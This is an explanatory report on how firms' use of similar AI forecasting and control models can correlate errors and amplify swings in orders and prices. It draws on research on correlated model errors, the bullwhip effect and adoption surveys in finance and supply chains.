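# Systemic fragility when many firms use similar AI forecasting and control models

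## Similar models in many firms: the question and the basic concepts

Firms have long used statistical software to predict demand, prices and risk. Many now use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past data, and some have begun to let it decide how much stock to order, how much capacity to schedule, or what to buy or sell on a market. Systemic fragility here means the risk that firms' systems are similar enough to make the same mistakes at the same time, so that errors which would otherwise cancel out add up to large swings in orders or prices. This can happen even if each system works well by the standards of the firm that runs it.

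Suppose a hundred retailers buy a product from the same manufacturer and each sells 100 units a month. Each uses a forecasting model, a system that predicts next month's sales. The models are similar, and they all predict sales of 110 units for April. The manufacturer receives orders for 11,000 units instead of 10,000, and its managers mistake the increase for growth and pay for a new production line. But customers still buy only 100 units from each retailer. Every retailer has 10 units left over, so even with a correct forecast for May it orders only 90. The manufacturer can now make 11,000 units but receives orders for 9,000. Orders have changed by a fifth of normal volume even though customers bought the same amount as before. If the models had erred independently, some retailers would have ordered too much and others too little, and total orders would have changed little.

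In the example, a shared error leads many firms to take the same action, which changes the conditions on which their next forecasts are based. This feedback can make the swing larger than the original error. If the manufacturer cannot fill all 11,000 orders in April, for instance, deliveries slow down, retailers order further ahead to protect themselves, and orders rise again although sales have not. Even without AI, orders tend to vary more than the demand behind them, which is known as the bullwhip effect. In a financial market, the feedback works through the price. Funds that sell because their models predict losses push the price down, and that fall becomes an input to other funds' models.

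These links are not automatic, because ample stock can absorb an error, a planner can overrule a forecast, and an investor with a different view can buy what others are selling. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) warn that organisations with similar data and optimisation logic "could amplify demand for the same suppliers, transport capacity or inventory". This is an argument about what might happen, not an observation. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software, so the warning does not come from an opponent of the technology.

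### Forecasts, control rules and suppliers

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. The term does not distinguish between similar forecasts, similar control rules and a common supplier, which can occur separately.

Similarity between forecasts matters only when the forecasts are wrong. Two good models will both predict higher toy sales in December because toy sales do rise then, and they should agree. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much models err in the same direction on the same cases, and ranges from -1 to 1. Two models from different companies can have a high error correlation, but how high it is for real models has to be measured.

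A control rule turns a forecast and the firm's current position into an action. Two retailers with the same forecast of 110 units may have different rules, so that one restocks its shelves at once while the other, which keeps three months of stock, orders nothing. Conversely, two investment funds may disagree about where a share price is going and still sell on the same afternoon, because both have a rule that cuts risky holdings once volatility (the size of recent price movements) passes a set level. Giving the funds different forecasting models would not prevent this, because their forecasts did not cause the sales.

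A common supplier creates a different risk, that the supplier itself fails. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, gives the example of a faulty software update that causes several institutions' trading systems to miscalculate risk at the same time. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in a policy note developed from a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, list concentration among suppliers and uniformity of models as separate features of AI. Concentration makes suppliers hard to replace when one fails, while uniformity gives institutions correlated exposures even when every supplier is working normally.

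A common supplier can lead to similar forecasts if its customers run one model on much the same data. But an ice-cream chain and a tyre dealer may license the same planning software, train it on their own sales, and make unrelated errors. Market concentration is therefore a poor measure of ρ. In 2026 the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK financial firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. These figures are useful for judging what an outage could do, but they are very weak evidence of whether the firms' forecasts err alike. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported a more relevant figure from the 2024 round of the same survey, though it still counts contracts rather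 than errors. The top three suppliers of models made up 44% of all reported model providers.

### How much error survives averaging

The manufacturer in the example cares about the total of the hundred orders, or equivalently their average. The error in that average depends on two quantities. The first is the size of each firm's typical error. If the model is right on average, the mean of a firm's squared monthly errors is the variance, σ². Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is in the same units as the orders and can serve as the typical error. The second quantity is the correlation between two firms' errors, ρ, which is the mean of the products of their errors in each month, divided by σ². If the firms overestimate and underestimate together, the products are mostly positive and ρ is close to 1. If their errors are unrelated, positive and negative products cancel and ρ is 0.

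Now take N firms, each with error variance σ², and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. The average error is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Squaring the sum gives N² products. In N of them an error meets itself, and the mean of such a product is σ². The other N(N-1) pair up two different firms, and the mean there is ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N-1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1-ρ)/N + ρ]

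As more firms join, the term with N in the denominator shrinks but the ρ term does not.

A more intuitive way to express the same result is to ask how many fully independent forecasters would produce an average just as reliable. For independent forecasters the variance of the average is σ² divided by their number. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving gives the effective number of forecasters:

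Effective number = N / (1 + (N-1)ρ)

As the number of firms grows, the equivalent number of independent firms approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, a group of any size is equivalent to at most five independent firms.

Suppose the forecast error of each of the hundred retailers has a standard deviation of 10 units. The total order is a hundred times the average order, so its typical error is also a hundred times that of the average.

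| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of forecasters | Typical error of the average (units) | Typical error of the total order (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.4 | 141 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 456 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 879 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 1,000 |

The effective number falls fastest at low correlations. A correlation of 0.01, too small to notice when comparing two firms, already halves it, and a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by more than nine-tenths. The opening example required a total that was 1,000 units too high. If the errors are normally distributed, independent forecasts will in practice never produce such a month, because it lies ten standard deviations out. It happens about once in six years when ρ = 0.2 and about one month in eight when ρ = 0.77.

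The formula also shows that a more accurate model does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose all the retailers switch to a system that halves each firm's typical error, from 10 units to 5, but raises ρ from 0.2 to 0.77. The typical error of the average falls only from 4.6 units to 4.4, so the manufacturer is hardly better off, even though every retailer's forecast is much more accurate.

Real firms differ in size, which the simple version ignores. When firms are weighted by market share, H, the sum of the squared shares, replaces 1/N, and the variance becomes σ²[(1-ρ)H + ρ]. Suppose five retailers each hold a tenth of the market and the other ninety-five split the remaining half equally. With independent errors, the typical error of the weighted average rises from 1 unit to 2.3, because a few large firms dominate the average. With ρ = 0.2, it rises only from 4.6 to 4.9. Once errors are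 noticeably correlated, breaking up large firms does little to reduce the error of the average.

Two other simplifications matter more. First, the calculation treats ρ as a constant, but models may err independently in ordinary months and together in unusual ones. Cecchetti and colleagues note that AI models learn about rare events slowly because past data contain few of them, so predictions of extreme outcomes may be poor or missing altogether. A value of ρ estimated from quiet years could therefore be far too low for unusual months. Second, the formula describes forecast errors, but the manufacturer receives orders, and the control rule determines how much of a forecast error reaches an order. With the same ρ, a rule that changes orders by half of any change in the forecast halves the error in the total, while a rule that changes orders by more than the forecast changed enlarges it.

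### How many firms use AI, and how many let it act

The best current source on AI use in finance is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October 2026. According to DIGIT, 196 firms responded and 86% of them were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the samples differ between rounds. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found similar adoption worldwide, at 81% of surveyed financial firms, with 40% of industry respondents at an advanced stage.

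The UK survey also separates advice from action, at least for AI agents, which are AI models that act repeatedly with little human direction. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% used agents to support human decisions. Agents could act within predefined rules at 46% of firms, needed human approval only for certain actions at 22%, and could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at 2%. A firm can appear in more than one of these groups. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding, which have little to do with forecasting. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

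A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, seems to contradict all this. According to the trade publication Banking Dive, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. The most likely explanation is that the report uses "autonomy" more broadly. If the term includes acting within preset limits, the 58% should be compared with the UK survey's 46%, and the gap is unremarkable.

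The supply-chain figures come from consultancies and software vendors, not regulators, and deserve less weight. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17% were redesigning their processes at once, while the other 83% were adding AI step by step. Its analyst Caleb Thomson said that even among successful adopters few had "truly embedded AI into their core operations". SalesTechStar's *Blue Yonder Survey* reports that 45% of supply-chain leaders surveyed by Blue Yonder, which sells planning software, were using machine learning and predictive AI, but only 8% were using AI agents. In a January 2026 poll of 514 leaders for RELEX, another vendor, 47% were using or planning AI for inventory and supply optimisation, 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to decide, and 10% would trust it to decide alone, according to SupplyChainBrain's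 *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions*.

So in both sectors AI mostly advises. McDaniel (2026) spoke with dozens of supply-chain executives at Gartner's conferences. They agreed that AI had been part of their processes for at least a decade, mainly as machine learning in forecasting software, but most did not let its output drive autonomous activity. In a separate release, Gartner (2026) adds that most "agentic" features now on sale answer queries and make recommendations, and that vendors who promise end-to-end autonomous planning before 2027 are overstating what is possible. Even so, money is moving towards autonomy. Gieger and Metzger cite a Gartner forecast that spending on supply-chain software with agent features will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030.

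A model that only gives advice can still cause harm. The hundred retailers got into trouble without an AI agent because their planners accepted the number on the screen. A person adds a delay and a chance to object, but these are useful only if the person sometimes objects. A count of AI agents also misses some automatic orders. Gartner's recommended starting uses include forecasts that no planner touches, for products with stable sales, and automatic changes to the settings that govern restocking. Both uses are modest and sensible, but each removes a point at which someone might have noticed that 110 looked high.

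### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no regulator or researcher appears to have traced a real swing in orders or prices to firms' use of similar AI models. The closest recent case is a rise in French bond yields. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds pursue similar strategies across many government bond markets with a good deal of borrowed money, and that funds cutting back their borrowing contributed to the rise. The report attributes this shared effect on prices to leverage, not to AI. It also cites recent incidents with AI agents as evidence that agents are hard to control, but does not connect them with any market move.

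The lack of a confirmed case in trading is expected, because so few firms let AI act alone. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), and the Bank is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. Supply chain firms have used machine-learning forecasts for years, but the lack of a confirmed case there is weak evidence against the risk, because a case would be hard to prove. Orders swung widely before anyone used these forecasts. To attribute part of a swing to shared model errors, an investigator would need to know which model each firm used, what it predicted and how closely the firm followed it, and competing firms have little reason to pool such records.

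## Why separately built models make the same errors

Firms rarely publish their forecasts, but researchers can put the same questions to many AI models and compare the mistakes. Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can also produce forecasts. Only a few measurements exist for models that predict sales or prices from past numbers alone.

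### Language models choose the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 LLMs to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One, on HuggingFace, a site that hosts AI models, has answers from 349 LLMs to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, has answers from 71 LLMs to 14,042 questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average across pairs was about 60%, compared with a third if the models had picked at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

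Some models agree because one was built on the other, as with two Meta models that gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A firm that bought both models to get more varied answers would have gained almost no variety.

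Exam questions are a poor substitute for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of yes. Each error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was almost the same, 0.78, when Spiro dropped the 27% of questions whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data. All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

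These models are several generations older than those firms can buy in late 2026. A bigger problem is that both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of exactly 1, because only the outcome would vary from one question to the next. So part of the 0.77 correlation would appear between any two forecasters on these questions. Spiro compares it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

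Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the LLMs' answers. But they also moved towards what eventually happened, and after allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the LLMs. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, since their average squared error was about half that of the best of the three. A planner who has a single forecast to work from and many products to order in a short time may have more reason to copy it.

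### Four proposed causes

Shared training data is the most common explanation. The major LLMs all learn from large parts of the public internet, so if people who write about new technology tend to overstate how soon it will arrive, every model can learn the same bias. Spiro found weak evidence for this. Human forecasters' biases across five topics, measured before ChatGPT existed, had a correlation of 0.87 with the LLMs' biases, as one would expect if the models had absorbed them from human writing, but five topics is a very small sample. The same mechanism operates in ordinary statistical models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that when models share their most informative inputs, they make similar errors and their other differences have little effect. Two retailers that both use last year's sales and the holiday calendar in their forecasts will probably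 make similar errors, whatever other inputs they add.

A second explanation is that the models share an architecture (their mathematical structure) or a base model that several companies have trained further. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, two methods built from decision trees had strongly correlated errors, and so did two neural networks. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much more often two LLMs gave the same answer when both were wrong if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. The last row of the table is the sum of their coefficients for each model's accuracy and for the combination of the two.

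| Feature of the pair | Extra agreement on HuggingFace (percentage points) | Extra agreement on Helm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more to whether models shared errors than which company built them. This makes it harder for firms to get independent errors by buying from different suppliers, because firms want accurate models and the accurate ones make similar errors. The regression does not explain why. Better models may have stopped making the easy, idiosyncratic mistakes, leaving questions with one very tempting wrong option. Some answer keys could also be wrong, in which case every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error.

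For numerical forecasts, part of the link between accuracy and correlation is plain arithmetic. Suppose several models forecast the same quantity, say total sales of a product in April. Each model's error has an unforeseeable part, such as a sudden heatwave, which is identical for all of them, and an avoidable part, which is the model's own. Call the variances of the two parts U and A, and let the avoidable parts be independent of each other and of the unforeseeable part. Then

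ρ = U / (U + A)

If U and A are both 50, ρ is 0.5. If better models reduce A to 10, ρ rises to 0.83, although the models have nothing more in common than before. The error variance of a large group's average forecast is about ρ times that of each model, which is 0.5 × 100 = 50 before the improvement and 0.83 × 60 = 50 after it. The higher correlation does no harm here because the shared part of the error hasn't grown. A high ρ is dangerous when a different model could have avoided the shared part.

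The remaining explanation is preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour answers preferred by people or by another model standing in for them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let ten copies of a small Meta model trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the group's forecast. The copies bet on questions with two possible answers, only one of which was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%, and running forty copies did not help.

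To find the source of the correlation, Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after preference tuning. In Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, tuning raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version almost nine times larger. In another model the correlation rose by 0.46, but before tuning that model was right only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Tuning probably raises the correlation by concentrating a model's output on a few favoured answers, so that copies that used to differ by chance stop differing. Turning down the setting that controls randomness had a similar effect, raising the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85.

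This is good evidence about firms that run the same model, but much weaker evidence about firms that run separately built ones, because the before-and-after comparisons were between copies of the same model. When Begin and colleagues paired models from four different families, all already tuned, the correlation was 0.40. Spiro suggests that tuning also makes different companies' models behave more alike, which is plausible but untested. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues accept that this may have inflated all their correlations.

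### Similar models or difficult questions

All these figures depend on a judgement about how often unrelated models would fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier research set that baseline too low because it accounted for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, so he is partly correcting his own work.

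Differences in question difficulty can cause unrelated models to make many of the same errors. Suppose two models with nothing in common answer 100 questions, half easy and half hard. Each gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Someone who knows only the 60% figure would expect both to be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 questions, but they are both wrong on about 25, nearly all of them hard. The correlation between their errors is 0.375, and a hundred such models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, even though no model has influenced or copied another.

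Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of every question from the models' answers. They treated each answer option separately, so that a tempting wrong option counted as difficult to reject. When they applied this method to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

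This method is inconclusive because it has to infer a question's difficulty from the models, and difficulty is not a fixed property of the question. If all the models in a sample have the same weakness, they fail the same questions, and the method classifies those questions as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated to each other when analysed without other companies' models. The similarity among them became visible as the researchers added other companies' models to the sample. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a standard type of statistical model, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Analysed alone, they looked independent, although they were not. The method can therefore miss the similarity within a group of near-identical models, and more data of the same kind will not reveal it.

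Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently detailed account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so statistics cannot establish whether the similarity between models is real without a judgment about which explanations are reasonable. They leave the question open for Helm. On HuggingFace, where the models are more varied, they found two clusters that matched who had developed the models, not their accuracy or skill in particular subjects. They conclude that some of the similarity there is real.

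This dispute matters for explaining why a joint error happened, but not for measuring its size. In the example of the manufacturer whose hundred retailers all order too much in April, the retailers' use of similar models is the cause only if other types of model would have forecast April correctly. If every type would have been wrong, using a variety of models would not have helped. The manufacturer is left with the same unused production line in both cases. The size of the joint error depends on the raw correlation, before any allowance for difficulty, and Jo and colleagues' criticism does not change that number.

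### Models that forecast from numbers

Retailers have traditionally fitted forecasting models to their own sales histories. A time-series foundation model is instead a large neural network pre-trained on many series of numbers, such as electricity use, road traffic and web page visits, and it can forecast new series without further training. Google released one of the newest, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that it has 330 million parameters and learned from more than a trillion data points. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) warn that one model's faults can now affect many applications at once, whereas each application used to have its own model with its own faults.

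Developers train these models on much of the same public data. *IND-Eval* (2026), an audit of training sources, reports that TiRex-2 learned from the data behind Amazon's Chronos models and from a public collection called GIFT-Eval-Pretrain, most of which also went into TimesFM-3. *TSFMAudit* (2026) reports that, among older models, TimesFM 2.0 used part of Moirai 1's training collection and Kairos used data from both Chronos and Moirai. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% had never been in any model's training data. The full extent of the overlap is unknown because some developers disclose little. *When, Not How Much* (2026) notes that the documentation for Moirai 1.1 does not describe its training data.

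There is one direct measurement of how strongly these models' errors correlate. Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, ran six models, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, on weather, electricity demand, share prices and commodity prices. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across domains. Six models with an error correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent models. Two of the six were successive versions of TimesFM and two belonged to the Chronos family, which probably raises the average correlation a little.

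Some of that correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen, and how much can be estimated roughly from the same experiment. Das and colleagues also produced forecasts with an LLM that read dated reports of relevant events along with the numbers. For weather and electricity, the errors of these forecasts had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.51 with those of the foundation models, and combining the two approaches cut the error in weather forecasts by 26% compared with the best foundation model. So a good part of the foundation models' shared error was avoidable, and arose because they all used only past numbers. For shares and commodities, the correlation stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 even with the event reports. Short-term price movements are close to random, so most of this error would remain whichever model was used.

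Overlapping training data may matter less than it seems if the shared input is the main cause of shared errors. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, forecast the condition of intensive-care patients with 14 models, most of which they had trained from scratch on hospital records. The average error correlation was 0.82 to 0.87, and the two foundation models, which had been trained elsewhere, were the least correlated of the models that had learned from data. So errors can evidently be highly correlated without pre-training on a common collection. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) reports that seeing a series in training improved results by at most 5 to 6% in the one model whose training data could be audited, so memorised series are unlikely to explain much of the correlation. Training on common data could still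 give models similar general tendencies, which is harder to test.

Models built by separate teams do not necessarily make independent errors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecasting project collected predictions from 28 models between April 2020 and November 2021. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that averaging the predictions would have reduced the error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. The actual reduction was 34%.

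### From the same series to different firms

In all these tests, the models forecast the same series. That suits investment funds, which all want to know tomorrow's price of the same share, but each retailer forecasts its own sales, and a burst pipe that closes one shop has no effect on another's customers. Such local events partly cancel out across a market. Islam and Mohammed (2026), who work for Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians, report in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* that in a typical month the spending of the median customer they studied moved by 32% of its average level, while the total for the whole market moved by only 7%. Even if two models have a correlation of 0.9 on one series, the correlation between two retailers could therefore be far lower.

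Retailers could still err together if a model repeats the same fault on any series of a certain shape. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series that grew quickly and then levelled off near 200, as sales of a new product might, and asked three foundation models for forecasts 48 steps ahead. The true values stayed near 200, but all three models predicted a decline, on average to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for its predecessor TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. Repeating the last known value was much more accurate. If a toy shop and a furniture shop both had a product at this stage and followed such a forecast, both would cut their orders, even though demand for their products is unrelated. The error appeared in long-range forecasts of artificial data, so it is a reason to test planning systems for this fault but does not prove that they have it.

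A second case concerns products that sell only occasionally, such as spare parts. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulation, sales occurred in 30% of periods, and all five foundation models they tried forecast too little, by nearly as much as if they had always predicted zero. TimesFM-3's single-number forecast is the median, the value that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and when most periods have no sales the median is zero or close to it. When Ebrahim and colleagues instead used the average of the model's predicted range of outcomes, nearly all the bias disappeared. The convention of reporting the median had therefore produced the error, and neither training data nor architecture is needed to explain it. A constant bias like this does not show up in a correlation coefficient, which measures how errors vary around their average. It also does not cancel across firms, so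 a hundred garages that stocked parts by the single-number forecast would run short together.

Jander and colleagues looked for shared faults more systematically, by feeding Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 artificial series with known properties. They report that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a series to stay where it is or keep moving in the same direction. This is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it seems, because the best long-range forecast for a series that fluctuates at random around a fixed level is almost a flat line, which will always look more persistent than the series. Their test of turning points is more convincing. The series rose and fell in phases of fixed length, so the next turn was predictable in principle. TimesFM-2.5 began to miss the turns when a phase lasted 25 steps and Chronos-2 when it lasted 50. Jander and colleagues suspect that the cause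 is the training data, which for both models contain many trends and regular cycles. The models did not share every fault, however, as Chronos-2 was much better than TimesFM-2.5 at reproducing a slow build-up followed by a sudden drop.

No published study appears to have measured the error correlation between commercial demand-planning tools, or between foundation models on retail sales. The best available substitute is to look at what a firm actually uses. Islam and Mohammed tested 24 forecasting methods, six of them foundation models, on Field Nation's customers. The company itself relied on last year's figure for the same month, adjusted for recent momentum. Oracle's planning software has long offered the same formula as a standard option. Firms that use this formula, which requires no AI, will all carry last year's one-off events into this year's forecast. For example, a retailer and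 its competitor that both had an unusually good April will both expect another one.

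## How forecasting turns small changes in demand into large swings in orders

Procter & Gamble found that families bought its Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers varied considerably, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble varied even more. Its executives named this pattern the bullwhip effect, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on its causes. The usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of the demand it faces. A ratio above 1 means that the firm amplifies changes in demand. Forecasting with a simple average and ordering by a sensible stock rule is enough to cause this.

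### The order-up-to rule

Many firms use the order-up-to rule to decide how much to order. A retailer sets a target for its stock, including goods already on order, and each month it orders enough to bring the total back to the target. Goods take L months to arrive (the lead time), so the target has to cover L months of sales. In the simplest version, the target is L times the forecast of monthly sales, and the forecast is average monthly sales over the last p months.

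If the target never changed, the retailer would order exactly what it sold last month, and its orders would vary just as much as its sales. But the forecast changes every month and the target changes with it:

Order = last month's sales + change in the target

When the average moves forward a month, it gains last month's sales and loses the sales of p + 1 months ago. The forecast therefore changes by the difference between those two figures divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. So

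Order = (1 + L/p) × last month's sales - (L/p) × sales p + 1 months ago

Now let sales in different months be unrelated, each with variance σ². The variances of unrelated quantities add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient, so the variance of orders is σ²[(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²]. Dividing by σ² and multiplying out gives the formula that Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) derived in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*:

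Bullwhip ratio = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of two months and a five-month average, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The typical swing in orders, measured by the standard deviation, is then about 46% larger than in sales. For example, if a retailer that normally sells 100 units a month sells 110 once, it orders 114 the next month, which is 10 more than usual to replace the extra sales and another 4 because its target has risen. Five months later the 110 drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the retailer orders 96.

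The formula unrealistically assumes that the retailer can return surplus stock for free, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference. The formula also leaves out changes in safety stock, the extra goods a retailer keeps in case sales exceed the forecast. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) shows that the formula is exact if safety stock is constant. If the retailer keeps re-estimating how much safety stock it needs, orders vary more, and the formula gives the minimum variation.

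The bullwhip ratio depends only on L divided by p. Doubling the lead time to four months raises the bullwhip ratio from 2.12 to 3.88, and doubling the length of the average to ten months lowers it to 1.48. But with a longer average, the retailer takes longer to notice a real change in demand.

A firm that replaces its forecasting model, AI or otherwise, with an equally accurate one can make its orders much more volatile. Chen and colleagues compare the moving average with exponential smoothing, another standard method, which gives more weight to recent months. When both methods have equally large forecast errors, exponential smoothing makes orders swing more, with a ratio of 2.87 in the example. Estimating a trend also makes a retailer's orders more erratic, even if sales have no trend, because the estimated growth rate itself fluctuates.

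### Other reasons why orders vary more than demand

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) begins with a retailer whose orders match its sales exactly. The retailer does not use past sales to forecast, its supplier always delivers in full after a fixed delay, there is no fixed cost for placing an order, and the price never changes. The paper identifies four causes of larger swings in orders, each of which arises when one of these conditions does not hold.

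In the formula above, orders vary more than sales because the retailer keeps updating its forecast. A retailer whose monthly sales are unrelated would do better to leave its forecast alone. But when high sales in one month tend to continue into the next, Lee and colleagues show that orders vary more than sales even if the retailer knows the pattern of demand perfectly and minimises its costs. If half of any departure from normal sales carries over to the following month, their formula gives a ratio of 1.75 when the target covers one month of sales and 2.64 when it covers three. A perfect model would not remove the bullwhip effect, because a retailer with good reason to expect higher sales is right to order more.

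Firms order in batches when each order has a fixed cost, such as a lorry's journey. A hundred retailers might each sell 25 units a week and order 100 units every four weeks. If a quarter of them order each week, the manufacturer receives orders for 2,500 units every week. If they all order in the same week, it receives orders for 10,000 units that week and none for the next three. In an article for managers, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) mention planning software that runs on a monthly or weekly schedule as one source of such surges. Temporary price cuts also bunch orders, because retailers stock up during the promotion and order little afterwards.

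In a shortage, firms order more than they need. If a hundred retailers each want 100 units and the manufacturer can supply only 8,000, it may fill the same share of every order, so that each retailer gets 80. A retailer that orders 125 gets almost 100 if the others still order 100. If all of them order 125, each gets 80 again, but the manufacturer now receives orders for 12,500 units, 2,500 more than the retailers want. Slower deliveries can inflate orders further, because a retailer that expects a longer lead time raises its target. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017) extends the formula to retailers that have to forecast lead times as well as demand. In that case, according to the paper, even a very long sales history does not eliminate the effect.

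The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is a current example of buyers inflating their orders during a real shortage. A single AI server needs roughly eight to ten times as much standard memory as a traditional one (Fortune, 2026), and new factories take years to build. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, said that "double booking" had increased in every severe shortage he had seen (Thairath Online, *Memory Chip Market Enters Crisis Mode Amid Severe Shortage*, 2026) and that many makers of PCs and phones had tried to order more memory than they needed (Tom's Hardware, *Memory hoarding and skyrocketing prices hit entry-level electronics demand, foundry orders*). None of these reports attributes the extra orders to shared AI models.

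The chipmakers have reason to worry about fictitious demand. During the pandemic, buyers overbooked and built up stockpiles, then stopped replacing them, and by the end of 2022 memory sales had fallen by almost a third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) reports that this time the three companies are asking buyers to name their own customers and disclose how much those customers have ordered. The chipmakers are also signing more three-to-five-year contracts, according to The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026), and some of these oblige the buyer to pay for the agreed volume even if it takes less. The Star gives scarcity as the main reason for the contracts, but the obligation to pay also makes fictitious orders expensive.

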